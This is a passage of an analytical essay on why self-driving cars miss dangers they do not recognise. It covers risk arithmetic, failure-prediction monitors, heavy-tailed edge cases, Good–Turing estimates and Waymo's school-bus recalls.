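The value r covers all three of Koopman's last conditions. If agents understand the scene in 98 per cent of requests, have the time and control they need in 98 per cent of those, and decide correctly in 99 per cent of the requests that remain, r is about 0.95. Even if agents met all three conditions every time, the car would still mishandle one situation per million miles because it never requests help with it.

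However, d and r play the same role in the formula, so a percentage point of improvement is worth about the same in either. Better detection does more in the table partly because d starts lower and has further to rise. In the third row, most of the remaining risk already comes from requests that end badly. By this arithmetic, then, the first condition is not more important than the others in every fleet. In practice, a company can find and correct its agents' mistakes because every request leaves a record, with video and an answer, but it has no such record of a request the car failed to send.

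These numbers depend on several assumptions. The formula counts a request that comes too late as no request, and it counts every situation that the car would mishandle and does not flag as one that goes wrong. It leaves out any new dangers that remote assistance creates, such as an agent wrongly answering a question that the car would have settled correctly by itself. It counts all mishandled situations equally, so it understates the importance of the unflagged ones if they tend to be worse, perhaps because the car enters them at full speed. It also holds r constant, although a power cut that floods the centre with requests would lower it. The residual is not a crash rate, because many mishandled situations end without a crash.

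The formula does not assume that misreadings and missing doubts are independent, provided that d is measured in situations the car would mishandle. The value of r must also come from such situations, because a company might resolve 99 per cent of all its requests safely and still have a much lower r if most of those requests concern empty bags.

### The incentive to ask less often

Remote staff cost money, and cars that stop to request help delay their passengers. Koopman warns that counting these requests works against safety if a company is under pressure to keep the number down. The quickest way to reduce the number may be to let cars proceed at lower confidence.

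Suppose the car in the first row of the table also asks 90 times per million miles about things it would have handled correctly, for a total of 99 requests. The developer then lowers the required confidence, the needless requests fall to 45, and d falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The car now sends only 53 requests, but the residual rises from 1.45 to 2.4. Better driving software could have reduced the requests just as much while making the car safer, and no one could tell from the number of requests alone which had happened.

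The same ambiguity affects the number of cars per agent. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) treats Waymo's ratio as evidence that the system handles the vast majority of situations by itself. The ratio suggests that the cars seldom need an agent's attention, but not that they were right whenever they drove without help. The same article reports that the Chinese company Pony.ai had reached 20 cars per remote operator by early 2025 and was aiming for 30 by year's end. At 30, each car can get a third less of an operator's time. Better driving, quicker answers or fewer needless requests could make up the difference, but so could a lower d.

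Mass disruptions add to the pressure. Koopman notes that the more cautious a car's rules for asking for help are, the larger the surge of requests a company must have the staff to handle. After an event like the San Francisco power cut, making the cars ask less often would help keep the streets clear, whatever its effect on d.

Koopman gives no example of a company that has made its cars ask for help less often to save money, and companies also have reasons not to. He warns that a company that cuts human involvement too far may go out of business after a high-profile crash. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, which is the opposite of what he fears. But every needless request costs the company money, whereas most missed requests probably cost it nothing, because nobody gets hurt.

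### What onboard collision avoidance changes

The developers reply that a car can avoid hitting something without detecting that it needs help, because its collision avoidance is always running.

This lowers λ in the formula, because λ counts only the situations that the car as a whole would mishandle. If collision avoidance corrects 80 per cent of the original ten errors, λ falls from 10 to 2 and the residual falls from 1.45 to 0.29. That is a larger improvement than any in the table, and it requires no change in the detection rate or the agents. Developers therefore have good reason to put much of their effort into the driving itself.

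The calculation assumes that collision avoidance corrects flagged and unflagged errors equally well. It may correct flagged errors better, because an obstacle that the sensors detect clearly is easier both to flag and to brake for. The car flags nine of the original ten errors. If collision avoidance corrects an average of 7.5 of those nine and 0.5 of the one unflagged error, λ is again 2, but the car flags only 1.5 of the 2 remaining errors. The detection rate is then 0.75 and the residual is about 0.58, twice as high as before. A developer who adds collision avoidance therefore has to measure d again on the remaining errors.

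Collision avoidance can also have the same fault it is meant to correct. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman points out that laser scanners did not prevent the Cruise bus crash or a Waymo car's collision with a utility pole. He attributes the Waymo collision to a different software defect and does not say whether the car had asked for help. Some errors also leave the car with no obstacle to brake for. If it mistakes a red light for green or wet concrete for ordinary road, its path may look clear until another vehicle crosses it or the wheels sink in.

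## The monitoring view: a second system can notice what the first one misses

If a car's confidence fails in the same places as its perception, a developer can add a monitor, a second component that does not drive but scores how likely the ADS is to fail in the present situation. When the score crosses a threshold, the car slows down, stops or requests help. A monitor that works turns an unrecognised case into a known-uncertain one.

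A monitor raises the detection rate d in the formula for residual risk, λ(1 − d·r). With the earlier starting figures (λ = 10, d = 0.90, r = 0.95), a monitor that catches half of the situations the ADS fails to flag raises d to 0.95 and cuts the residual risk from 1.45 to about 0.98 per million miles. The gain comes entirely from situations the ADS has not flagged, so a monitor that mostly flags the same situations as the ADS adds little.

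### When to act and when to ask

The basic rule for when a machine should decline to decide is older than driverless cars. C. K. Chow derived it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and in 1970 he worked out how errors fall as refusals rise. Let p be the probability that the machine's best answer is right, E the cost of a wrong answer and A the cost of asking a person. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, and asking costs A, so the machine should act only if

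(1 − p)E < A, or equivalently p > 1 − A/E.

Chow's rule thus derives the required confidence from how bad an error is compared with a needless question. Suppose a car is unsure whether a light is green. If running a red light is 20 times as bad as asking needlessly, the car should ask unless it is 95 per cent sure. A ratio of 20 is surely too low, and at 1,000 the car should ask unless it is 99.9 per cent sure.

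The rule gives the best decisions only if p is accurate. A model that is 99.95 per cent confident that a person in a yellow raincoat is a road sign will pass even the stricter test. Monitoring researchers are largely trying to find a better p, or at least a score that ranks situations correctly by risk.

With such a score, a developer can trade coverage, the share of situations in which the system acts, for a lower error rate in those situations. Researchers call the study of this trade-off selective prediction. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reports results for LaneSegNet, a network that draws the lanes around a car from its camera images. The paper counts a frame as a failure if the lanes were on average more than half a metre out of place. When the monitor rejected the 20 per cent of frames it rated riskiest, 32.9 per cent of the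 remaining frames were failures. When it rejected 40 per cent, 23.5 per cent were.

These figures imply that about 61 per cent of the additional rejected frames were failures and 39 per cent were fine. The monitor is clearly better than chance, but a robotaxi could not hesitate over two-fifths of its frames, especially if nearly a quarter of the rest were still failures.

### Disagreement and unfamiliarity

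One way to get a score is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of a network that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. The copies give similar answers where the training data are plentiful but tend to differ where the data are thin. The car runs every copy on each image and uses the spread of their answers as a measure of doubt. If five copies put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.95, 0.40, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.85, their disagreement is a good reason to slow down. The copies might also disagree about Koopman's damp road, which lies between the dry and wet examples in the training data.

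Five networks need about five times the computing power of one. Dropout, a method that needs less, runs a single network several times and switches off a different random selection of its units each time. Both methods still have the common-cause problem, because copies trained on data with the same gap may agree on the same mistake.

Another approach measures how unfamiliar the scene looks. The best-known example is SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested on three networks that steer from camera images. It works in four steps:

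1. A separate network, called an autoencoder, learns to compress images of ordinary driving and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly.
2. The monitor takes the average squared difference between the pixels of the original image and those of the rebuilt one. This is the reconstruction error.
3. The developer fits a probability distribution to the errors from ordinary driving and picks a threshold that only a small share of them, such as 5 per cent, should exceed.
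4. On the road, the monitor averages the error over the last few frames, so that one odd frame does not set it off, and raises an alarm when the average passes the threshold.

The test used 72 simulated drives on three tracks, at up to 30 miles per hour. Most drives included darkness, rain, snow or fog that the steering networks had never encountered. An alarm counted only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. At the 5 per cent setting, the best version caught 405 of 526 crashes and road departures, or 77 per cent, and 28 per cent of its alarms were genuine. At a stricter 1 per cent setting, it caught 56 per cent.

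In their introduction, Stocco and Calzana pair the 77 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in ordinary conditions, but their results table gives 4.6 per cent at that setting. The stricter setting had a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent but missed nearly half of the events.

The steering networks in this test had no way to signal uncertainty, so the driving system had not flagged any of the events that SelfOracle caught. That is encouraging, but fog and snow change the whole image. A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat on an otherwise ordinary street changes only a small patch, which an average over all the pixels could easily hide.

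*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it ignores what happens inside the driving network. Its only connection to that network is their shared training data. Later work therefore examined the driving system itself. One successor, ThirdEye, checks for trouble in attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence the driving network.

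### Learning from past failures

Some monitors learn from examples of failure, because a car may cope well with a strange-looking street and fail at an ordinary junction. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) divided about 150,000 video sequences from Swiss roads into three equal parts. They trained a driving network on the first part and ran it on the second to find its errors. They then trained a second network to predict those errors up to two seconds ahead, and tested both networks on the third part. They used separate data for the second network because a driving network makes unusually few errors on its own training data, and a monitor trained on those errors would predict too few failures.

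"Failure" meant that the network's speed or steering differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount. Hecker and colleagues then used the monitor to choose which tenth of the driving to hand to a person. Compared with handing over at regular intervals, this improved safety by 53 per cent when only large differences counted as failures, and by 7 per cent when small ones counted too. The monitor also did better than dropout. However, many failures occurred at junctions, partly because the driving network had no route and could not tell which way the driver meant to turn. The monitor may therefore have learned in part to recognise junctions.

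Disengagements in test cars provide more realistic examples. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used three months of records from BMW research cars. Its monitor learned from up to ten seconds of data before each disengagement and treated the car as a black box, using only its motion and the number of objects it had detected. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) added camera images and the car's planned paths. The combined monitor predicted over 86 per cent of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate just under 15 per cent. If the monitor made a prediction every ten seconds, the car would get a false alarm about once a minute.

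*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* explains that either the car's own safety measures or a person can trigger a disengagement. Disengagements triggered by people are especially valuable because some of them record a danger that the driver noticed and the car did not. A monitor trained on them can apply the driver's judgement in cars that have no driver. But it learns nothing from hazards that the driver also missed, and the Technical University of Munich acknowledged in its announcement of the work (TUM, 2021) that the software can predict only the kinds of situations it has seen before.

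In a 2026 paper, Advani and colleagues compared monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

| What the monitor uses | LaneSegNet (draws lanes) | VAD (plans a path from camera images) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the network's internal values | 0.729 | not compared here |
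| Internal values, after training on failures | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs, after training on failures (for VAD, also the car's motion and the driving command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |

Training on failures worked better than measuring unfamiliarity. More surprisingly, a monitor that used only the network's outputs did better than one that used its internal values, and combining the two did not clearly help. An outside body might therefore be able to build a good monitor without access to a company's network. This result does not answer the criticism of SelfOracle, though, because SelfOracle uses neither the network's internal values nor its outputs.

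A car can fail to recognise a danger because it misjudges something it has perceived or because it never perceives it at all. The LaneSegNet test covers only the first kind of failure. It measures how far a lane drawn by the network is from the real one, but only when the two are close enough to match. Lanes the network missed altogether do not count towards the error, and the test excludes frames without a single match.

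*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo, in a simulator. The monitor reads a quarter of a second of messages between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software, and estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. The paper tests it with cars cutting in on a highway and at a junction where Apollo had to cross other traffic.

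With a target false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the monitor raised an alarm before all 25 highway collisions and 98 of the 99 junction collisions. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the junction, enough time for the car to brake but not for a remote assistant to understand the scene. The precision figures imply that the monitor also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 highway runs without a collision and 26 of the 33 at the junction. Some of those runs may have been close calls that deserved an alarm. But the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run, so it would have caught nearly all the collisions even if it could not tell which runs were dangerous.

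The results for individual frames are more informative. In the last three seconds before a collision, the monitor flagged 49 per cent of frames on the highway and 65 per cent at the junction. Cheng and colleagues then spent six hours of simulation searching for situations the monitor misjudged and retrained it on them, which raised the figures to 56 and 75 per cent. Of the dangerous frames it had missed before retraining, it still missed 69 per cent on the highway and 52 per cent at the junction. A monitor based on reconstruction error, adapted from SelfOracle to read the same messages, flagged only 11 per cent of the dangerous highway frames.

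Because the monitor reads Apollo's messages, it misses some of what Apollo misses. If the perception software never reports a pedestrian, that pedestrian is missing from the monitor's input too, although an object that appears in some messages and not in others might leave a usable trace.

### Asking a language model what looks odd

Large language models add knowledge from outside the driving data. Even if no yellow raincoat appears in a developer's recordings, a language model has been trained on many descriptions of people wearing them. It could supply some of the top-down reasoning that Cummings says self-driving cars lack.

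Elhafsi and colleagues proposed a monitor of this kind in *Semantic anomaly detection with large language models* (2023). An object detector lists the objects in view, a program turns the list into a text description, and a language model checks whether anything in the description might mislead the car. Their examples include a lorry carrying traffic lights and a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. The trouble comes from the combination of objects, as with Koopman's person, pole and stop sign. Each object is familiar and the detector may label it correctly, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images could easily miss the problem.

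Language models are slow for use in a moving car. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) addresses the delay with a two-stage system. The fast first stage converts the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists from ordinary operation. If none is similar, a larger model reasons about whether the anomaly matters. While it does, the planner keeps to paths from which the vehicle can still carry out a safe fallback.

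A written list of detected objects can't include a pedestrian the detector missed. Vision-language models avoid this gap because they take the camera image itself as input. They can still misread the image, and they add a second source of false alarms.

### Conformal prediction and the threshold for asking

Every monitor needs a threshold. SelfOracle sets one by assuming that reconstruction errors follow a distribution of a particular shape. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, can set one without that assumption.

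To use it here, a developer collects n situations that the ADS mishandled and that were not used to train the monitor. The monitor scores each one, and the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the developer allows the monitor to miss at most a share α of failures, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 failures and α = 5 per cent, k is 5. The score of a new failure is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the order, so it has a 5 per cent chance of being below the threshold.

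The guarantee holds for any monitor, even a useless one. If the scores were random, the threshold would drop until the car flagged about 95 per cent of ordinary driving as well. Conformal prediction can therefore guarantee a detection rate, but the number of false alarms depends on the quality of the monitor. Guaranteeing a high rate also requires many recorded failures. A 99.9 per cent guarantee needs at least 999, because with fewer, k rounds down to zero and the car has to flag everything.

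The method assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new situation comes from the same mix as the collected ones. This assumption is the method's weak point for unrecognised cases, because the collection contains only failures that somebody has already found. SelfOracle set its threshold from a fitted distribution instead, but its false alarms show what can happen when conditions change. Its designers aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and got 4.6 per cent in ordinary conditions, but 11.9 per cent in unfamiliar light and weather.

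Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all failures. A monitor guaranteed to catch 95 per cent of failures could still miss every one involving a yellow raincoat, if these made up less than 5 per cent of the total. How far any method can detect truly unfamiliar inputs is a separate theoretical question.

### A thousand false alarms for every real one

Suppose one unrecognised danger arises per million miles, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these dangers but raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles. A fleet that drives 6 million miles a week will meet about six such dangers. The monitor will catch 5.7 of them on average and raise about 6,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. A test for something very rare produces mostly false alarms even when it is accurate, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

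A remote centre could handle the number of alarms, which amounts to 36 an hour. With 70 agents on duty, as Waymo had in February 2026, each would get one about every two hours. Keeping the agents alert would be harder. An agent working 40 hours a week would meet a real danger about once a year, among roughly a thousand alarms that came to nothing, and would have a few seconds to recognise it.

One false alarm per 1,000 miles is also far better than SelfOracle's performance. SelfOracle judged driving in stretches of about three seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent means a false alarm roughly every 65 seconds, or every half mile at 30 miles per hour. The table applies its two settings to the same imaginary fleet. Results from a 2019 simulator experiment would not carry over exactly to real streets, but they give a sense of scale.

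| Monitor | Share of dangers caught | Miles per false alarm | Real dangers caught per week | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 95% | 1,000 | 5.7 | 6,000 |
| SelfOracle, 5% setting | 77% | about 0.5 | 4.6 | about 11 million |
| SelfOracle, 1% setting | 56% | about 12 | 3.4 | about 500,000 |

The experiments behind published precision figures contain far more failures than ordinary driving does. In the Apollo test, a third of the highway runs and three-quarters of the junction runs ended in a collision. The same monitor would have far lower precision on real roads, where almost every mile is uneventful.

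### Slowing down without calling anyone

An alarm can trigger an automatic response instead of going to a person. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a position paper on autonomous machines by Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), proposes building in general rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Designers would define separately what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway might reduce its speed, while a delivery robot in a factory might stop at once.

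Chow's rule shows why this is attractive. If one alarm in 1,050 is real, a response that always prevents the harm is worthwhile when the harm is more than about 1,050 times as bad as a needless response. Stopping in traffic to wait for an agent may not be worthwhile to prevent minor damage, but losing a few seconds by easing off the accelerator is easily worthwhile to prevent a serious injury.

Slowing from 50 to 40 kilometres per hour shortens a car's stopping distance from about 14 metres to about 9, assuming firm braking at 7 metres per second squared. It also gives the perception software more time and more images before the car reaches the hazard, and reduces the energy of any collision by about a third. The car could stop only if the alarm persisted, and call a person only if it was still unsure after stopping. If 1 per cent of the 6,000 false alarms led to a call, the centre would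 receive 60 needless calls a week.

Slowing down can also be dangerous, as it was when the Cruise car braked to a halt in the middle of a junction. Drivers behind may not expect it, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers is already relatively small in rear-end crashes. If one needless slowdown in 1,000 injured somebody, 6,000 a week would cause six injuries, more than the 5.7 dangers the monitor catches in that time. A developer would have to measure that risk before lowering the threshold.

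Slowing down also helps little when the car doesn't know what to avoid. A car that approaches wet concrete slowly still drives into it, and one that has mistaken a red light for green may spend longer in the junction. Marron and colleagues suggest watching other road users for clues. If one lane is empty and the next holds a long queue, the empty lane is probably blocked, and the car should join the queue even if it sees no obstacle. They give the example of motorists in Japan in 2011 who turned round when they met a tsunami. Some of them had perhaps seen only the other cars turning. Marron and colleagues also accept that a machine "may not always be aware that it is in need of help", and want passers-by to be able to warn it and a control centre to be able to overrule it.

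## The experience view: more data and better models will make unrecognised cases rare

Many developers would rather prevent the driving software's mistakes than rely on a monitor to catch them. They aim to train better models on more driving until the car misreads very little. In the formula for residual risk, this lowers λ, the number of situations the car would mishandle, and the residual risk falls in proportion even if the car gets no better at detecting its own errors.

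Adding data and improving models suits unrecognised cases because it doesn't rely on the car detecting its own uncertainty. A car that has learned to recognise people in yellow raincoats can brake for one without requesting help.

### Turning a rare case into training data

When a car mishandles something, engineers find the recording, gather or create similar examples, and retrain the software. After checking that nothing else has got worse, they send the new version to the fleet. Every car then benefits from one car's mistake in a way that human drivers cannot benefit from each other's.

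The right recordings are hard to find because, when a safety driver takes over from a test car, the log records the takeover but not the reason for it. *DRARL* (2025), a method for retraining driving software on logged disengagements, therefore looks for the reason first. Its tests include casual takeovers and takeovers caused by problems outside the driving policy, since training on either would be wasted effort.

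Engineers can also search the recordings of uneventful drives for perception errors. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, describes Hologram, a tool that tests a perception network on a fleet's stored data and then retrains the network. His slides show a network failing to detect one person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. People are not unusual objects, so a developer who collected only pictures of strange objects would not have found these errors.

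A fleet may drive for years before it encounters a second mattress in the road, but engineers can place one in a thousand positions in a simulator and vary the light, the traffic and the speed of the car. In his slides, Koopman rates simulation as highly scalable and cheaper than road testing, but he warns that it must be realistic enough and that it "only tests things you have thought of". Generative models, which produce new scenes after training on real ones, partly address the second problem because nobody has to script each scene. Koopman expects them to help with some unusual combinations but not to be sufficient, because they have statistical limits of their own. For example, a model trained on very few handheld stop signs may not generate realistic ones.

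End-to-end training uses a single network instead of a separate planner that works only from a finished model of the street, so a faint trace of a pedestrian might still affect the car's path. Tesla and the British company Wayve are among the developers that use this approach. However, engineers may have trouble locating a fault in such a network. Koopman suspects that when an end-to-end system learns an unwanted behaviour, it can be very hard to work out which training data will remove it.

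Reasoning models bring the general knowledge of language models into the driving software. Before producing a plan, they reach intermediate conclusions, for example that a bus has stopped, children may cross and the car should wait. The chip maker NVIDIA has released such driving models. The hope is that a model can work out what to do about a combination of circumstances that is new to it, as a person would. But a sensible written explanation doesn't prove that the car will drive accordingly.

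### Light and heavy tails

Whether more data and better models will make unrecognised cases rare depends on how the remaining mistakes are distributed. Koopman's 2018 slides compare what a billion miles of testing would do for two imaginary cars, each of which meets one dangerous surprise per million miles.

The first car's surprises form a light tail of 100 kinds, each of which turns up once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles the developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, each of which turns up once per 100 billion miles. In the same distance the developer sees only about 1 per cent of these kinds, and fixing them raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

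Both developers have logged about 1,000 surprises and have worked equally hard. If a kind of surprise turns up on average once every m miles, and occurrences are independent, the chance of not meeting it in N miles is e^(−N/m). For the first car this is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and for the second it is e^(−0.01), or 99 per cent. The table extends the calculation to ten billion miles and adds a mixed case, in which 100 common kinds cause half the surprises and 100,000 rare kinds cause the other half. The table assumes that every fix works and does no harm.

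| Kinds of surprise | Miles between surprises at the start | After fixing all kinds seen in 1 billion miles | After fixing all kinds seen in 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, equally common | 1 million | about 22 billion | practically unlimited |
| 100,000, equally rare | 1 million | 1.01 million | 1.1 million |
| Mixed | 1 million | 2.0 million | 2.1 million |

The mixed case is probably the most realistic and the most misleading for a developer. The first billion miles halve the risk, which looks like excellent progress, but the next nine billion reduce the remainder by only about 5 per cent. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman called this a ceiling. He argued that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing alone, and that cars would also need a way to detect that they had met a surprise.

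In 2026 he illustrated the problem with a lottery. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets to learn what the lottery pays out will almost certainly miss the most important outcome, the jackpot, because the odds are about 1 in 292 million. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile, so a large data set can easily lack the kinds that matter most.

The best reply to Koopman is that fixing one kind of case may also help with similar kinds if the model generalises. A lesson about yellow raincoats, for example, may help with yellow ponchos and orange overalls. Koopman's second example assumes that fixing one kind does nothing for the other 99,999. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that fixing any member of a family fixes the rest. A billion miles then raises the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. With 100 families of 1,000 kinds each,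 the distance rises to 22 billion miles, the same as for the light tail. A better model can therefore turn a heavy tail into a light one without more data. Developers are counting on this when they build larger models and teach them to reason.

### Estimating what remains

Nobody can count the kinds of surprise that have never happened, but a developer can estimate how often they will turn up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If a log holds n surprises and f₁ of them are of types that appear only once, then

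chance that the next surprise is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n.

If a log contains 1,000 surprises and 400 of them are of types seen only once, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is about 40 per cent. A surprise picked at random from the log, had it arrived last, would have been new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 400 of the 1,000. The next surprise should be about as likely to be new.

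According to *NOVA* (2026), the error of such an estimate is on the order of one over the square root of the sample size, ignoring some smaller terms. For 1,000 surprises, that is about three percentage points. If the car meets one surprise per million miles, an estimate of 40 per cent means a new type every 2.5 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would then meet between one and two new types a week.

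The rule gives different estimates for Koopman's two cars even though their logs are equally long. The first car's log would contain practically no types seen only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. The second car's log would contain about 990, so the estimate would be 99 per cent. In the mixed case, it would be about 50 per cent. A company that keeps a well-sorted log could therefore find out which kind of tail it faces.

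Sorting the log is difficult because the number of types seen only once depends on how broadly each type is defined. There will be many if every unusual garment counts as its own type, but few if they all count as "person in unusual clothing". Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, allow a practical definition, under which a failure is new if the fixes already made would not deal with it. A type of accident that engineers wrongly believe they have fixed would still count as new when it recurs.

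A developer who recalculates the estimate every week and launches in the first good week will tend to pick a week when the estimate looks good by chance. Li and colleagues also address this problem, with a procedure that gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on recordings of AI coding assistants, and the same mathematics would apply to cars if the assumptions held.

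Their proofs give the experience view some support in principle. If the possible outputs can be numbered one by one, the test conditions stay the same and each test is independent, the chance of an unseen failure never rises and eventually approaches zero. But the proofs do not show how long this takes. Li and colleagues note that for any limit set before looking at the data, some distribution has a tail heavy enough to keep the unseen share near 100 per cent. The assumptions are also hard for a robotaxi fleet to meet, because it moves to new cities and changes its software every few weeks or months.

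The log also contains only surprises that somebody noticed, so the estimate doesn't cover types that leave no trace. This matters especially for unrecognised cases.

The other problem is that one sighting may not be enough to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to conditions for which the data fall short of a required minimum. In Koopman's light-tailed example, if retraining needed at least ten examples of a kind, 46 per cent of the kinds would still have too few after a billion miles. The car would then meet a surprise every 2.2 million miles, instead of every 22 billion if one example were enough. Another billion miles would cut the share to 0.5 per cent. A light tail can therefore look heavy until there are enough examples of each kind.

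### Which kind of tail robotaxis face

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide. By 2026 he was more confident. He wrote that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes and that catching enough of them is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all. He argues that companies have already admitted this by hiring remote assistants. The hiring is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company facing a light tail would also need remote assistants until it had worked through the common cases.

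Waymo's recalls are more direct evidence. They have covered collisions with chains and gates (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*), failures involving school buses, and a flooded road (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported two more, one after cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes. New kinds of failure were still appearing after more than 270 million driverless miles.

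These five subjects are all different, so the Good–Turing estimate would be 100 per cent. That figure is almost meaningless with only five cases, and recalls are biased towards variety because a company normally recalls a given fault only once. Some of the variety also comes from Waymo's expansion. A fleet that stays on city streets never encounters a closed freeway lane, so we can learn little from that recall about how many surprises remained on the streets where Waymo started.

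On balance, the record favours a heavy tail, or at least a mixed one, if one counts kinds of failure. It is less clear that the tail is heavy if one counts injuries. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer. None of the recalls for school buses, chains and gates, or closed lanes involved a reported injury. The rare kinds of failure may be mostly harmless, or the fleet may not have driven far enough to encounter the harmful ones.

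Fleet growth will help to settle this. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars. At the mileage per car of early 2026, that fleet would drive a billion miles in about nine months. If the tail is light, new kinds of cases should quickly become rare. If it is mixed as in the table, with one surprise every two million miles after the common cases are fixed, the fleet would meet about 13 surprises a week instead of two. The car would then look worse in the news, though it would be just as safe per mile.

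### School buses as a test of retraining

If the cycle of failing and fixing works anywhere, it should work for stopped school buses. They are large and yellow, with flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm, and Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the company's cars navigate thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, past the extended crossing arm and near children who were getting off. It then drove down the road past the stop arm on the other side of the bus. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

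They had certainly happened elsewhere. According to NPR, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases by early December, including one with a student still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six in Atlanta since May.

Waymo explains this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December for 3,067 cars. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes treated a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

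So the car had perceived the bus but misjudged what to do about it. Waymo does not say in the recall report whether any of these cars requested help. Its engineers found the cause in October and, between 5 and 17 November, sent out a correction that gave staying put priority over getting out of the way. No collisions had occurred. The Atlanta count starts in May, but the faulty release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, so any of the six cases that came before then had some other cause.

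The violations continued, with at least four in Austin after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January 2026. They did not all have the same cause. On 12 January, the car queried a remote agent about whether the bus had active signals, and the agent wrongly answered no, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and the company refused. *Wired* reported in March 2026 that the district's attempt to help train the cars had also failed.

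On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when every car had the corrected software. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

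Both statements can be true, and neither gives a rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the recall query came nearly 51 weeks after that. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85 per cent of them would have come after the fix. If only a bare majority did, the weekly rate would have fallen by about four-fifths, though school holidays would change that figure somewhat. NHTSA's notice gives no exact split. Waymo's count of citations is no better as a measure, because an incident need not lead to a citation, and the first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one.

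Peña said that Waymo was confident it was better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman is unimpressed by this comparison, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* he mentions rough estimates that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many violations as people do. The Austin district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, but they also encounter far more buses, so the comparison depends on the number of encounters, which neither side gives for Austin.

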